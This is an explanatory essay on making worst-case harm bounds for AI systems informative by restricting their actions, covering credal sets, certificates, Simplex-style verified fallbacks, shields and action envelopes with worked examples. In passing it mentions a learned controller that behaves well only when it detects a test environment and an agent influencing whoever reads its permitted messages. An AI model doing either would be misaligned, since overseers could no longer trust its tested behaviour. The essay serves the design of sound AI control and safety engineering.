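# Restricting what an AI system may do so that worst-case bounds on harm stay informative

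## Worst-case harm bounds and how they lose their content

A worst-case harm bound is an upper limit on the probability that a system causes harm, and it must hold however the uncertain parts of the world turn out. Some researchers want quantitative limits for advanced AI systems that are at least as strict as the safety certification of aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Testing alone cannot supply these limits, because it can show that a system fails but gives little evidence that a system is safe when no failure is found. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated in detail over several months. Users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

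A worst-case bound on harm is easy to make true but hard to make useful. For example, "the probability of harm is at most 1" holds for every system. Accounting honestly for what nobody knows about an AI system's surroundings tends to push the bound towards 1. Apart from learning more about the world, the main way to lower it is to limit what the system can do.

### A robot crossing a road

Suppose a small robot has to cross a road in two moves. The first successful move takes it from the kerb to the middle, the second takes it to the far side, and a failed move leaves it where it was. We know only that each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The example and its numbers come from Liell-Cock and Staton's *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (2026). We count it as harm if the robot ends up in the middle of the road, where a car could hit it.

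A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its environment. Here it is a pair of numbers, the success probabilities of the two moves. The *credal set* is the set of world models that the evidence does not rule out, so it contains every pair with both numbers between 0.6 and 0.9. The robot ends in the middle if exactly one of its moves succeeds. The probability of this is 0.18 if both numbers are 0.9, 0.48 if both are 0.6, and 0.42 if one is 0.9 and the other 0.6. No other pair gives more than 0.48, because the probability is linear in each number separately and so reaches its maximum at a corner of the range. So 0.48 is the *upper probability of harm*, the highest probability of harm that any model in the credal set assigns to an action or policy.

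Why not take an average? That would need a probability for each pair, and nobody has one. The usual name for uncertainty of this sort, which resists any probability, is Knightian uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) offers the picture of a committee in which each member holds one precise probability function. The upper probability is then the figure of the most pessimistic member. (A Bayesian variant, which belongs with the screening of single actions, weights the members by how plausible the data make them.)

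A *certificate* is a checkable proof or derivation that a bound holds under stated assumptions. The calculation above could serve as a certificate for the robot, under the assumption that each move succeeds with probability 0.6 to 0.9. Certificates matter because checking one can be far easier than finding it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Dalrymple (2024) proposes using black-box AI systems to search for proofs and a checker to decide whether the proofs are correct. The checker would be simple enough for people to verify by hand.

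### The bound for a policy nobody has verified

The robot's plan was fixed: try to move, twice. A capable AI system usually runs a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far, and nobody has verified that rule. The bound then has to cover every policy the system could turn out to be running. Write C for the credal set, A for the *action set* (the actions the system is able to carry out, as opposed to those it proposes), and Π(A) for all the policies that use only actions in A. The bound is

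B(A) = max P(harm | m, π), over all models m in C and all policies π in Π(A).

(Strictly this is a supremum, since the probability may approach its highest value without reaching it.)

Taking the maximum over policies gives the same number as if an enemy who knew the true world model had picked the actions. Because it assumes the worst policy, a certificate for B(A) holds however the system was trained and whatever goes on inside it. It holds even if the system detects features peculiar to the test environment and behaves well only there, a case that worries Dalrymple and colleagues.

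If an agent can run code, send messages and move money, some sequence of its possible actions almost certainly ends badly under some model of the world that nobody can exclude. B(A) is then close to 1. A *vacuous bound* is too close to 1, or too similar for all actions, to guide a decision. An *informative bound* is low enough to meet a stated risk limit and can separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

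### Width and time

The robot example shows how a wide credal set makes a bound uninformative. If nothing is known about the robot's reliability, each success probability may lie anywhere from 0 to 1. The set then includes a model in which the first move always succeeds and the second always fails. Under that model the robot always ends in the middle of the road, so the upper probability of harm is 1.

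The worst-case bound depends heavily on how the unknowns are related. If a robot's two moves must share the same unknown success probability p, the chance of ending in the middle is 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5. If the two probabilities can differ, the bound doubles to 1. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that, in general, more independent unknowns mean a larger credal set. The robot has only two unknowns, but an agent that deals with customers, markets and other people's software has more than anyone could list, and an analyst needs a reason to assume that they vary together.

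Long running times have the same effect. Suppose that each action may have a probability of up to 0.01 of causing harm, whatever has happened before. The probability of completing n steps without harm can then be as low as 0.99^n. The bound on the probability of harm passes one half after 69 steps and reaches 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 0.99996, after 1,000 steps. An agent that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes.

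If the analysis gives only a separate probability of harm for each step, and not how harm at one step depends on harm at another, the bound rises even faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that when the correlation between two events is unknown, the probability that at least one happens can be as high as the sum of their probabilities. The same holds for more than two events, so a hundred steps with a 0.01 probability of harm each give a bound of 1.

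Now suppose the system may take only actions whose upper probability of harm is at most 0.000001. Either calculation then gives a bound of about 0.001 over a thousand steps. The bound is lower because the system can do less, not because anyone has learned more about the world. It still grows with each step. At one action a second, it passes 0.01 in a little under three hours and reaches one half after eight days, so whoever sets a per-step limit has to know how long the system will run.

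Errors in the world model accumulate in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy proved safe over n steps, relative to a model that may be wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The proof then supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that the policy meets its specification in the real world. They suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This keeps the guarantee for each period informative and gives people a chance to correct the model, although the risks of successive periods still add up.

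### Narrowing the credal set or restricting the actions

The formula for B(A) contains two sets, the models and the policies, and shrinking either of them can lower the bound.

Shrinking the set of models takes evidence. If the robot's owners run enough test crossings to exclude success probabilities below 0.85, the upper probability of harm falls from 0.48 to 0.255. An engineer could get the same 0.255 without testing by writing "0.85 to 0.9" into the model. The arithmetic would still be correct and the certificate would still pass its check, but the true success probability might well be below 0.85, and the bound would no longer cover that case.

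The philosophical case for wide credal sets rests on the difference between a coin that has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin nobody has ever tossed. A single probability of 0.5 for both hides this difference, whereas a credal set can put the tossed coin at 0.5 and the untossed one anywhere from 0 to 1. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines an evidence-based view on which the set has to include every probability function that is in some sense compatible with the evidence. Deleting a model because it raises the bound is therefore dishonest. The risk remains, but the reported figure no longer includes it, and a reader of the certificate has no way to notice.

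Some philosophers don't think ignorance calls for a range of probabilities. A committed Bayesian can say that 0.5 is the noncommittal probability that an unfamiliar coin lands heads. This approach seems a poor fit for harm bounds, because it would treat a hazard nobody has studied exactly like one known from long experience to occur half the time.

Even honest narrowing may stall. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses the problem of "inertia", in which an agent with a wide credal set remains ambivalent whatever it observes. This can happen if the set for the unfamiliar coin includes every possible starting opinion, however resistant to evidence. One such opinion gives heads a probability of 99 per cent, with the weight of a million imaginary tosses behind it. After a hundred real tosses, fifty of them heads, that probability is still very nearly 99 per cent. An equally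 resistant opinion favours tails, so the set still spans almost the whole range from 0 to 1. More tosses don't help, because the set always contains opinions resistant enough to barely change. Excluding these opinions would solve the problem, but the evidence does not rule them out, and the known ways of escaping inertia apparently create new conflicts with the demand that beliefs reflect only evidence. Someone therefore has to judge which opinions to exclude, and the certificate should list that judgement among its assumptions.

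Restricting actions changes the system without changing beliefs about the world. An engineer can keep the robot off the road by putting up a barrier, but writing down a narrower range doesn't make its wheels reliable. The restriction does assume that the system cannot carry out actions outside A, which is a serious assumption for software.

### When the removed action was the way out

Removing actions can never raise B(A), because the maximum over a subset of policies cannot exceed the maximum over the full set. This argument no longer applies if blocking an action triggers a replacement that the system could not perform before, because the replacement is a new member of the action set.

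There is another quantity, however, that removal can make worse:

V(A) = min over policies π in Π(A) of the max over models m in C of P(harm | m, π).

This is the lowest upper probability of harm that a policy could reach. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) use the same construction for rewards in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. They value each action by its lowest expected reward over a credal set, then take the available action with the highest value. Removing actions can lower that highest value or leave it unchanged.

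Suppose the robot is in the middle of the road with a van approaching. The upper probability of harm is 0.05 if it goes on, 0.5 if it stays put and 0.9 if it turns back, and it must choose one of the three.

| Actions left | Bound for an untrusted policy, B(A) | Best achievable worst case, V(A) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| go on, stay, turn back | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| go on, stay | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| stay, turn back | 0.9 | 0.5 |
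| stay | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Forbidding the robot to turn back only helps, while forbidding it to go on doesn't help and removes its escape. A rule that freezes the robot improves the bound for an untrusted policy from 0.9 to 0.5, but under that rule even a perfect controller faces up to a 0.5 chance of a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues have the same worry about switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. Doing so is not safe, so something trustworthy must be ready to bring the car to a safe state.

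### Harm relative to doing nothing

An absolute bound may include risk that has nothing to do with the system. Suppose an AI system schedules maintenance on a power grid. Without the system, the probability of a serious blackout this winter could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.3, and under every model in the credal set the system adds at most 0.001. The absolute bound is 0.301, which is useless for judging the system because a system that does nothing would already have a bound of 0.3. A *relative harm bound* is an upper bound on how much a system adds to the probability of harm compared with a baseline such as doing nothing. Here it is 0.001, which a regulator could act on.

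The order of the calculation matters. One has to subtract the baseline inside each world model and only then look for the worst model:

max over m in C of ( P(harm | m, π) − P(harm | m, doing nothing) ).

Computing the two ranges separately and comparing their extremes gives 0.301 minus 0, which brings back all the background uncertainty. For an untrusted policy, the maximum also runs over Π(A), as before.

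ARIA's current programme thesis, the second version of *Safeguarded AI*, written by Ammann in May 2026, uses this relative form. Its example is a specification that caps how likely the system may make a bad result, "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". The 2024 version, by Dalrymple, spelled out a stricter reading, which concerns the probability that the AI controller harms someone who, under the same resolution of the unknowns, would have come to no harm had the AI done nothing. The two readings can give different results. Suppose the grid system prevents a blackout in one winter out of ten and causes one in a different winter out of ten. The total probability of a blackout is the same as if the system had done nothing, yet in a tenth of all winters people suffer a blackout that they would otherwise have been spared. Bounding the probability of such counterfactual harm also bounds the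 difference in total probability, but the reverse does not hold.

Relative bounds also have weaknesses. They depend on the choice of baseline, and "doing nothing" is a bad baseline for a car already at speed, where causing no more harm than an idle controller is too low a standard. In an appendix on the definition of harm, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore measure outcomes against a default that varies with the context. Subtracting a baseline also cancels only what would have happened anyway, so it doesn't help where the models predict different effects from the system's own actions. For a capable agent in an open environment, those differences are probably the larger part of the problem.

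### Guaranteed safe AI and four ways to restrict a system

Dalrymple and colleagues combine these pieces in a proposal they call guaranteed safe AI. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier. Ideally the verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Failing that, it may produce a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation. In the formal version, the world model may return a credal set for each state and action. The model must also cover all future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible, it must overapproximate these effects conservatively, allowing for everything the real environment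 might do and more. For example, instead of predicting what a person will do, the model can specify a class of possible behaviours, and the verifier then has to check that the specification holds for each one.

Conservative overapproximation protects a certificate from being false, but it also drives the bound towards 1. One objection is that the world is too complex to model adequately. The proposal's answer is that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible, but critics of the framework remain unconvinced. Even if the answer is right, accurate models might arrive late, and some uncertainty about people and institutions would surely remain. A system that has to work under a wide credal set therefore needs limits on its actions.

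The *advanced controller* is the capable but unverified component, such as a learned policy. A restriction's *permissiveness* is how much of the controller's behaviour it lets through. Designers want as much permissiveness as the risk limit allows, and they have four main strategies for achieving this.

- With a *fallback controller*, a simpler component verified to keep the system safe from certain states, the advanced controller may act freely as long as the system stays inside the *recoverable region*, the states from which the fallback keeps it safe under every model in the credal set.
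- Engineers can compute an *action envelope*, a limit on permitted actions, before use and enforce it during use, often through a *shield* that blocks or replaces any action the precomputed safety analysis does not permit.
- A reversibility requirement confines the system to *reversible actions*, those whose effects someone can undo within a stated time and to a stated tolerance.
- Screening estimates the harm of each proposed action just before the system would take it, and passes the decision to a human when no available action stays below the limit.

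## Acting freely only while a verified fallback can still recover

The Simplex architecture pairs an advanced controller with a verified fallback, which takes over before the machine can leave the states from which the fallback can recover. Lui Sha and colleagues devised it so that engineers could try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment. The engineers must show that the system stays recoverable, which depends on the machine, its surroundings and the fallback, but they do not have to show that the advanced controller works well.

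This saves a great deal of work for learned policies. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that verification gets no harder as the advanced controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. A laboratory could therefore retrain its network every week and keep the same certificate.

### Two controllers and a switching rule

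A machine can be unharmed even when it is too late to prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no controller can stop it in time. A monitor that waited until the next moment looked dangerous would act too late. The monitor has to keep the car inside the recoverable region, where a controller can still prevent a crash.

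At each step the advanced controller proposes an action. A decision module works out where that action could lead, then either passes it on or gives control to the fallback. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable region for a machine with one known law of motion, and the definition extends naturally to a credal set C. Write β(s) for the action that the fallback takes in state s, and F(s, a) for the set of next states that at least one world model in C allows after action a. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states such that

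- no state in R is harmful, and
- whenever s is in R, all of F(s, β(s)) is in R.

The switching rule is to carry out the proposed action a if all of F(s, a) lies in R, and otherwise to carry out β(s).

The proof that this works is an induction on the number of steps. Suppose the system is in R at some step. If the decision module passes the proposal, every possible next state is in R by the switching rule. If the fallback acts instead, every possible next state is in R by the second property. So a system that starts in R is still there after one step, after two steps and after any number of steps, and R contains no harmful state. (For a machine that moves continuously, the check must also cover what happens between steps.)

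In this proof, the advanced controller only proposes actions. Even if the imaginary enemy in the formula for B(A) chooses every proposal, those that could lead out of R never take effect. The rule also avoids forbidding the only way out, which was the danger for the robot in the middle of the road. R contains only states from which the fallback can recover, so the fallback can always safely replace a blocked action.

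The proof so far rules out harm entirely, a standard most real machines can't meet. If some model in C assigns even a tiny probability to every next state, F(s, a) contains every state and R is empty. One remedy is to let F(s, a) leave out next states whose total probability is at most ε under every model. The risk of leaving R then grows with running time. With ε at one in a billion and two decisions a second, the bound on that risk is about 6 per cent for a year of continuous running.

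The induction also requires that the advanced controller affect the world only through its proposals. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, design their system around this requirement, using a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine. The sensors, motors, monitor and fallback belong to the other, where an attacker who breaks into the first can't reach them. The monitor can also switch to the fallback if the network's output arrives late. They tested the system on a pendulum and a wheeled rover. A software agent that writes and runs its own code would be much harder to isolate.

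### How fast may a vehicle go?

Suppose a vehicle has 40 metres of clear road ahead. Its advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, and the fallback brakes as hard as it can until the vehicle stands still. Braking from speed u takes u²/(2b) metres if the brakes deliver b m/s². A vehicle that starts at v m/s covers 0.5v + 0.25 metres during the half-second and ends it at v + 1 m/s. The decision module may therefore allow the acceleration only if

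0.5v + 0.25 + (v + 1)²/(2b) ≤ 40.

The highest speed from which the vehicle may accelerate now depends on b, the braking the engineers can guarantee. If they can guarantee 8 m/s², that speed is about 20.7 m/s. Starting from that speed, the vehicle travels 10.6 metres while accelerating and uses the remaining 29.4 metres to stop. If the engineers cannot rule out packed snow and can guarantee only 3 m/s², the credal set is wider and the permitted speed falls to about 13.1 m/s.

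| Guaranteed braking (m/s²) | Highest speed from which the vehicle may accelerate (m/s) | Time for a kilometre at that speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 20.7 | 48 seconds |
| 3 | 13.1 | 76 seconds |
| 1 | 7.5 | 2 minutes 14 seconds |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | over 9 minutes |
| 0 | none | never arrives |

The upper probability of a collision is zero in every row, as long as the brakes perform as the engineers guaranteed and the 40 metres stay clear. Greater uncertainty slows the vehicle but doesn't change the bound. Without the switching rule, the vehicle would keep its speed and the bound would rise towards 1.

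The vehicle loses this protection if engineers assume a braking deceleration of 8 m/s² when the road may allow only 3 m/s². It can then begin the manoeuvre at 20.7 m/s, and on the bad road it is still travelling at about 17 m/s when it reaches the end of the clear stretch.

If a disturbance can cancel all braking, no moving state is recoverable. A parked vehicle is still in R, but the decision module will never let it set off. The bound on harm is then as tight as it can be, but the vehicle is useless. Much of the dispute about these methods depends on the separate question of whether an AI agent in an open environment has anything like brakes.

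### Assumptions the fallback can do without

Certifying the fallback can require weaker assumptions than certifying the whole system. Weaker assumptions exclude fewer world models, so they are more likely to be true. To prove that a car will reach its destination without a collision, an engineer would need assumptions about how other drivers respond, what the cameras can detect in fog, and how the network handles junctions that were not in its training data. Proving that the car can stop in time requires much less. The engineer needs a lower limit on braking, a sensor that never overstates the gap ahead, and a limit on how fast anything else can enter that gap, but doesn't need to predict whether a cyclist will turn left if the car can stop either way.

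An engineer can therefore work with two credal sets. The narrow set assumes a dry road and orderly traffic, and the car uses it to plan routes and drive smoothly. The wide set includes the narrow one along with many other conditions, and it defines the recoverable region. If observations contradict the narrow set, the fallback takes over, and its certificate still holds because it never relied on that set. The narrow set then affects how well the car drives, while its safety depends on the wide set. This works only if the car has stayed recoverable under the wide set all along, so a forecast of dry roads may change the route but can't justify driving faster than the wide set allows.

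The fallback should also share as few parts as possible with the advanced controller. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². A fallback that measures distances with the same camera as the advanced controller gets little of this benefit.

### Fallback plans that nobody verified in advance

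For many machines, a verified fallback is hard to build. When the dynamics and safety limits are linear, engineers can compute a fallback and a switching rule together by solving a standard type of optimisation problem. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) report that no direct method exists for nonlinear systems. Their paper, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (cyber-physical systems, or machines under computer control), presents a design that does not need a verified fallback. An unverified neural network or optimiser may propose fallback plans, and the decision module checks each plan while the machine runs.

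One cycle goes as follows.

1. The advanced controller proposes a single command.
2. The fallback planner produces a sequence of commands that begins with the proposed one and should end somewhere safe. A car's sequence might steer to the side of the road and stop.
3. The decision module checks whether the sequence is *permanently safe*. This means that, whatever the allowed disturbances do, the machine stays within its safety limits while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command for ever.
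4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module keeps the old one.
5. The machine carries out the first command of the stored sequence, and the module deletes that command unless it is the only one left.

Mehmood and colleagues prove two theorems about this cycle. The first says that if the machine starts with a permanently safe sequence, and the module accepts only permanently safe sequences, the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers output. The proof is again by induction, with the stored sequence in place of R. After the machine carries out the first command, the rest of the sequence is permanently safe from the new state, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe sequence.

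A module that rejected every proposal would satisfy this theorem, so safety alone proves little about the design. The second theorem, on transparency, gives conditions under which the system executes the advanced controller's own command at every step. Each of the controller's commands must lead to states from which a permanently safe sequence of commands exists. The planner must find a permanently safe sequence beginning with that command whenever there is one, and the module must accept every such sequence. Real planners miss some safe sequences and real checks reject others, so designers can approach full transparency but shouldn't expect to reach it.

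In the first case study, simulated robots start on a circle of radius 10 and must cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 of each other. Both controllers choose accelerations by numerical optimisation, which the researchers deliberately cut short to make the controllers unreliable. In a run with seven robots, the planner produced an unsafe sequence at the eleventh step, and the robots safely followed the stored sequence instead. In a run with twelve robots, the module rejected proposals ten times. All twelve reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724.

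The second study used simulated F-16 aircraft that start evenly spaced on a large circle and all fly towards its centre. The advanced controller steers each aircraft straight to the far side, which would cause a collision. The planner uses neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system covers only two aircraft at a time. With three aircraft, the networks on their own let two pass within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. The same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, with the limit set at 1,500 feet, kept the aircraft at least 1,602 feet apart. With fifteen aircraft, the networks on their own failed again, while Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart as they flew in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

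The run with four aircraft shows more about permissiveness. Both arrangements were safe, but the networks on their own kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and sent them on wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet of each other and interfered much less with the direct course. An unverified fallback can therefore reduce performance less than the same component would as an ordinary safety system, because the module intervenes only when it has to.

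A margin of half a foot is meaningful only in a deterministic simulation, where the module can calculate exactly where each aircraft will be. In wind, it would have to check every path the aircraft could take. Mehmood and colleagues tried such a check on the seven robots. It took about two milliseconds on a laptop, but the set of possible positions widened with each step because a stored sequence of commands doesn't react to events. An ordinary fallback corrects its course, so it should generally be able to recover from more states under the same uncertainty.

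### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, it stays in control until a person re-enables the advanced controller, if anyone ever does, so a rover that brakes for an obstacle would never reach its target. Phan and colleagues add a second rule for returning control, and they retrain the advanced controller while the fallback is driving. Neither addition affects the induction proof. The return rule only has to keep the advanced controller from resuming with an unrecoverable action, and retraining doesn't matter to the proof because it assumes nothing about the advanced controller.

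The simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 metres to stop. The decision module switches to the fallback if the next step would bring the nearest obstacle within the braking distance plus a margin of 0.21 metres. The fallback brakes, picks a clear direction at random and moves off again. The module switches back once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. From that distance the rover cannot trigger another switch for at least four steps, which stops the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

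The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and these gave the network about 71,000 retraining updates. The researchers tested the network without any fallback from 1,000 starting points, before and after retraining. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training improved the network less than the 71,000 updates did, probably because the updates concentrated on situations that had caused trouble. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these figures mostly measure how well the network learned one course.

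A controller can become permanently dependent on its fallback if the algorithm training it learns only from the corrected actions. Phan and colleagues used two methods to train controllers to balance a pendulum. In the first, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable action and the algorithm learned only from the replacement. These controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, typically after about 15 steps. In the second, the algorithm received the unrecoverable action itself with a heavy penalty, and the resulting controllers never proposed one in testing. The certificate still holds for a controller that depends on its fallback, but the system spends much of its time in fallback mode. Hobbs and colleagues likewise intend run-time assurance to add to people's confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

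The third system is an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. It cannot take back a dose, so its fallback can only turn the pump off. A state is recoverable if blood glucose will stay above the lower safety limit of 4 mmol/L with the pump off. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network and ran it on 10,000 simulated cases. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 cases. Retraining then removed the fault, and the fallback took over in none of the remaining 9,600. But the certificate covers only low blood glucose. A state certified as recoverable may still lead to glucose above the upper limit of 11 mmol/L, which turning the pump off does not prevent.

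### Enlarging the recoverable region

The advanced controller may act freely only inside R, so a larger R is more permissive. R cannot include states from which every possible controller would fail. For a car heading towards a wall, full braking works from every state where a crash can still be avoided. For most machines the certified region is much smaller than this limit, partly because the fallback is simple and partly because the proof methods are conservative. Nesti and colleagues, for example, certify their pendulum's fallback on an ellipsoid that fits inside the true region, so the advanced controller cannot act freely in the states between the two.

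Hobbs and colleagues describe how to enlarge a small safe set by simulation. Engineers often know a few states in which a machine can safely remain, such as a parked car, an aircraft flying in a holding circle or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A state is also recoverable if the fallback reaches one of these from it without harm on the way. The decision module can test this while the machine runs by simulating the fallback from that state. Longer simulations can identify more recoverable states, but their predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

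In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute safe regions for a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its path. A single region for all conditions can contain only states from which the fallback recovers on every bend the path might have, so they divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and computed a separate region for each in advance. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the fallback. While driving, the robot applies only the regions for the bends it may meet before recovery is complete.

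Narrowing a credal set this way is legitimate because the robot has evidence about the path ahead, but that evidence has to be good. The robot estimates curvature from neighbouring points on the path. Using a longer run of points smooths out noise but can make a sharp bend look gentle. The team used the longer run on the physical robot to prevent false alarms, so the certificate there depends on an estimate that can dangerously underestimate curvature.

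They also gave the robot two fallbacks. One drives at 1 m/s and recovers from more states, and the other drives at 1.5 m/s and recovers sooner. A proposed action passes if either could recover from the result. In 1,000 simulated runs of each version, the team reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. With both fallbacks available, the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path when the module switched, compared with 0.41 metres for the slow fallback alone and 0.39 for the fast one. The extra freedom was modest, but it did not make the robot less safe, as no run of any version went more than 0.982 metres off the path.

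In those runs the module looked one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, the minimum required for the induction proof. The simulation used the same equations as the certificate. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, a robot with the same look-ahead strayed up to 3.3 metres, and the physical robot deviated by up to 11.4 metres. A look-ahead of ten steps was nearly enough, but the robot with both fallbacks still crossed the one-metre line three times. Only fifteen steps, or 0.75 seconds, kept every version within the limit, with a worst deviation of 0.68 metres.

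The proof was sound, but none of the models it covered matched the real robot's behaviour. The longer look-ahead is a safety margin the team found by trial, without a certificate to support it. Jäger and colleagues suggest including wheel slip and motor delay in the verified model instead. That would widen the credal set, so it would probably shrink the recoverable region they had worked to enlarge.

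The robot then drove an urban test track three times with a look-ahead of twelve steps, controlled by a neural network that had learned from a human driver. Apart from switches at the start and end of the track, the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The module took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of the 50 milliseconds available.

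### Short checks and long guarantees

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that nobody needs to verify what a recoverable system will do over months or years, a task that critics commonly say is impossible for capable systems. However long the system runs, it is enough to check at each step that the advanced controller will keep it recoverable for the next step or two. If the system is predicted to leave the recoverable region two steps from now, the fallback takes over at the next step.

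The argument is sound for the advanced controller, and the delivery robot gives it some support, since its look-ahead was under a second even with the margin that the real world required. But the definition of R still involves a long horizon, because someone must show that the fallback keeps the system safe indefinitely from every state in R.

A car that has stopped in a safe place can stay there, but other fallbacks only gain time. The F-16s begin with a permanently safe plan to circle forever, but real aircraft could follow it only until fuel ran low. An insulin pump may turn itself off reliably, but a patient with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin indefinitely. In such cases, the certificate should state how long the fallback remains safe, and someone must be able to resolve the problem within that time.

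## Permitting only actions checked in advance

An action envelope may be a fixed list, such as the servers a program may contact, or a limit that depends on the situation, such as how far a dam may close its gate at each water level. The hard analysis happens before deployment, when there is time for a proof. During operation, a simple component only has to check whether a proposed action is inside the envelope.

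### Modelling a few variables instead of the world

An envelope can greatly reduce how much of the world a certificate has to model. Suppose the permitted actions can change only a few variables, the definition of harm mentions only those variables, and engineers have established limits on how anything else can affect them. Two world models that differ only about the rest of the world then give the same upper probability of harm. The credal set can therefore be wide enough to reflect real uncertainty about everything else without changing the bound.

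Joar Skalse, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, defends it with examples of narrow specifications, such as requiring that an AI system never copy itself to an outside computer, communicate only through one trusted channel, or never tamper with a particular sensor. He compares these to proofs that people already use. A cryptographer can prove a protocol unbreakable under stated assumptions without predicting who will use it, and an engineer can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Skalse concludes that the world model need not be complete, although he accepts that more ambitious specifications need more detailed models. Proving that a drug-design system never proposes a chemical that is harmful to swallow would require a detailed computational model of the human body, which does not exist yet.

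Even in a toy problem, leaving out details that don't affect safety can make the model much smaller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) analyses the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. A full model of the classic maze has about 10^50 states because it records which dots are left. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and a model without them has about 10^12 states.

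Permitting only actions checked in advance narrows what the bound covers. A proof that an agent uses only the trusted channel bounds the probability of a message leaving by another route, but critics point out that the agent can still influence whoever reads the messages it is allowed to send.

### Computing a shield

When a machine's safe actions depend on its state, engineers can compute a shield by treating the problem as a game against the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes this method for learning agents.

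A controller sets a dam's gate once a day. The system has five states: water levels 1 to 4, and a flood, which happens whenever the water rises above level 4.

| Gate | Ordinary day | Stormy day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| closed | up one level | up two levels |
| half open | no change | up one level |
| fully open | down one level | no change |

There are two exceptions. Water at level 1 cannot fall any further, and a storm at level 4 causes a flood even with the gate fully open, because the reservoir has no room for the surge.

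The weather is the controller's opponent and may send a storm on any day. The calculation has four steps.

1. Mark the flood as unsafe.
2. In each unmarked state, remove every action after which the weather could bring about a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no actions left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the first round, level 4 loses all three actions, so it becomes a marked state. Level 3 loses "closed", since a storm would raise the water by two levels. In the second round, level 3 also loses "half open" and level 2 loses "closed", because a storm could take the water to level 4, which is now marked. The third round changes nothing. The finished shield allows any setting at level 1, half or fully open at level 2, and only fully open at level 3.

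A controller that starts at one of these levels and obeys the shield will never cause a flood, whatever the weather. The shield blocks only actions after which the weather could force a flood. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) uses the term *winning region* for the states from which the system can always win, here levels 1 to 3. The winning region can be larger than the recoverable region of a particular fallback controller, because the calculation considers every way of staying safe.

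The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways of installing a shield. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the controller choose freely and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The certificate is the same in both cases.

The proof holds only while the environment behaves as the model assumes. In the 2017 method, a state counts as safe if the environment has already violated those assumptions, so the shield provides no guarantee from then on. If a dam upstream bursts and the water rises by three levels in a day, the valley floods even though the shield has worked as specified.

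### Rare storms and uncertain probabilities

The shield above never lets the water reach level 4, however rare storms are. A town that needs the water might accept a small risk of flooding, say 5 per cent. Suppose the probability of a storm on any day is between 0 and u, whatever the earlier weather. The risk of an action is then the highest probability of a flood that these bounds allow, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible afterwards.

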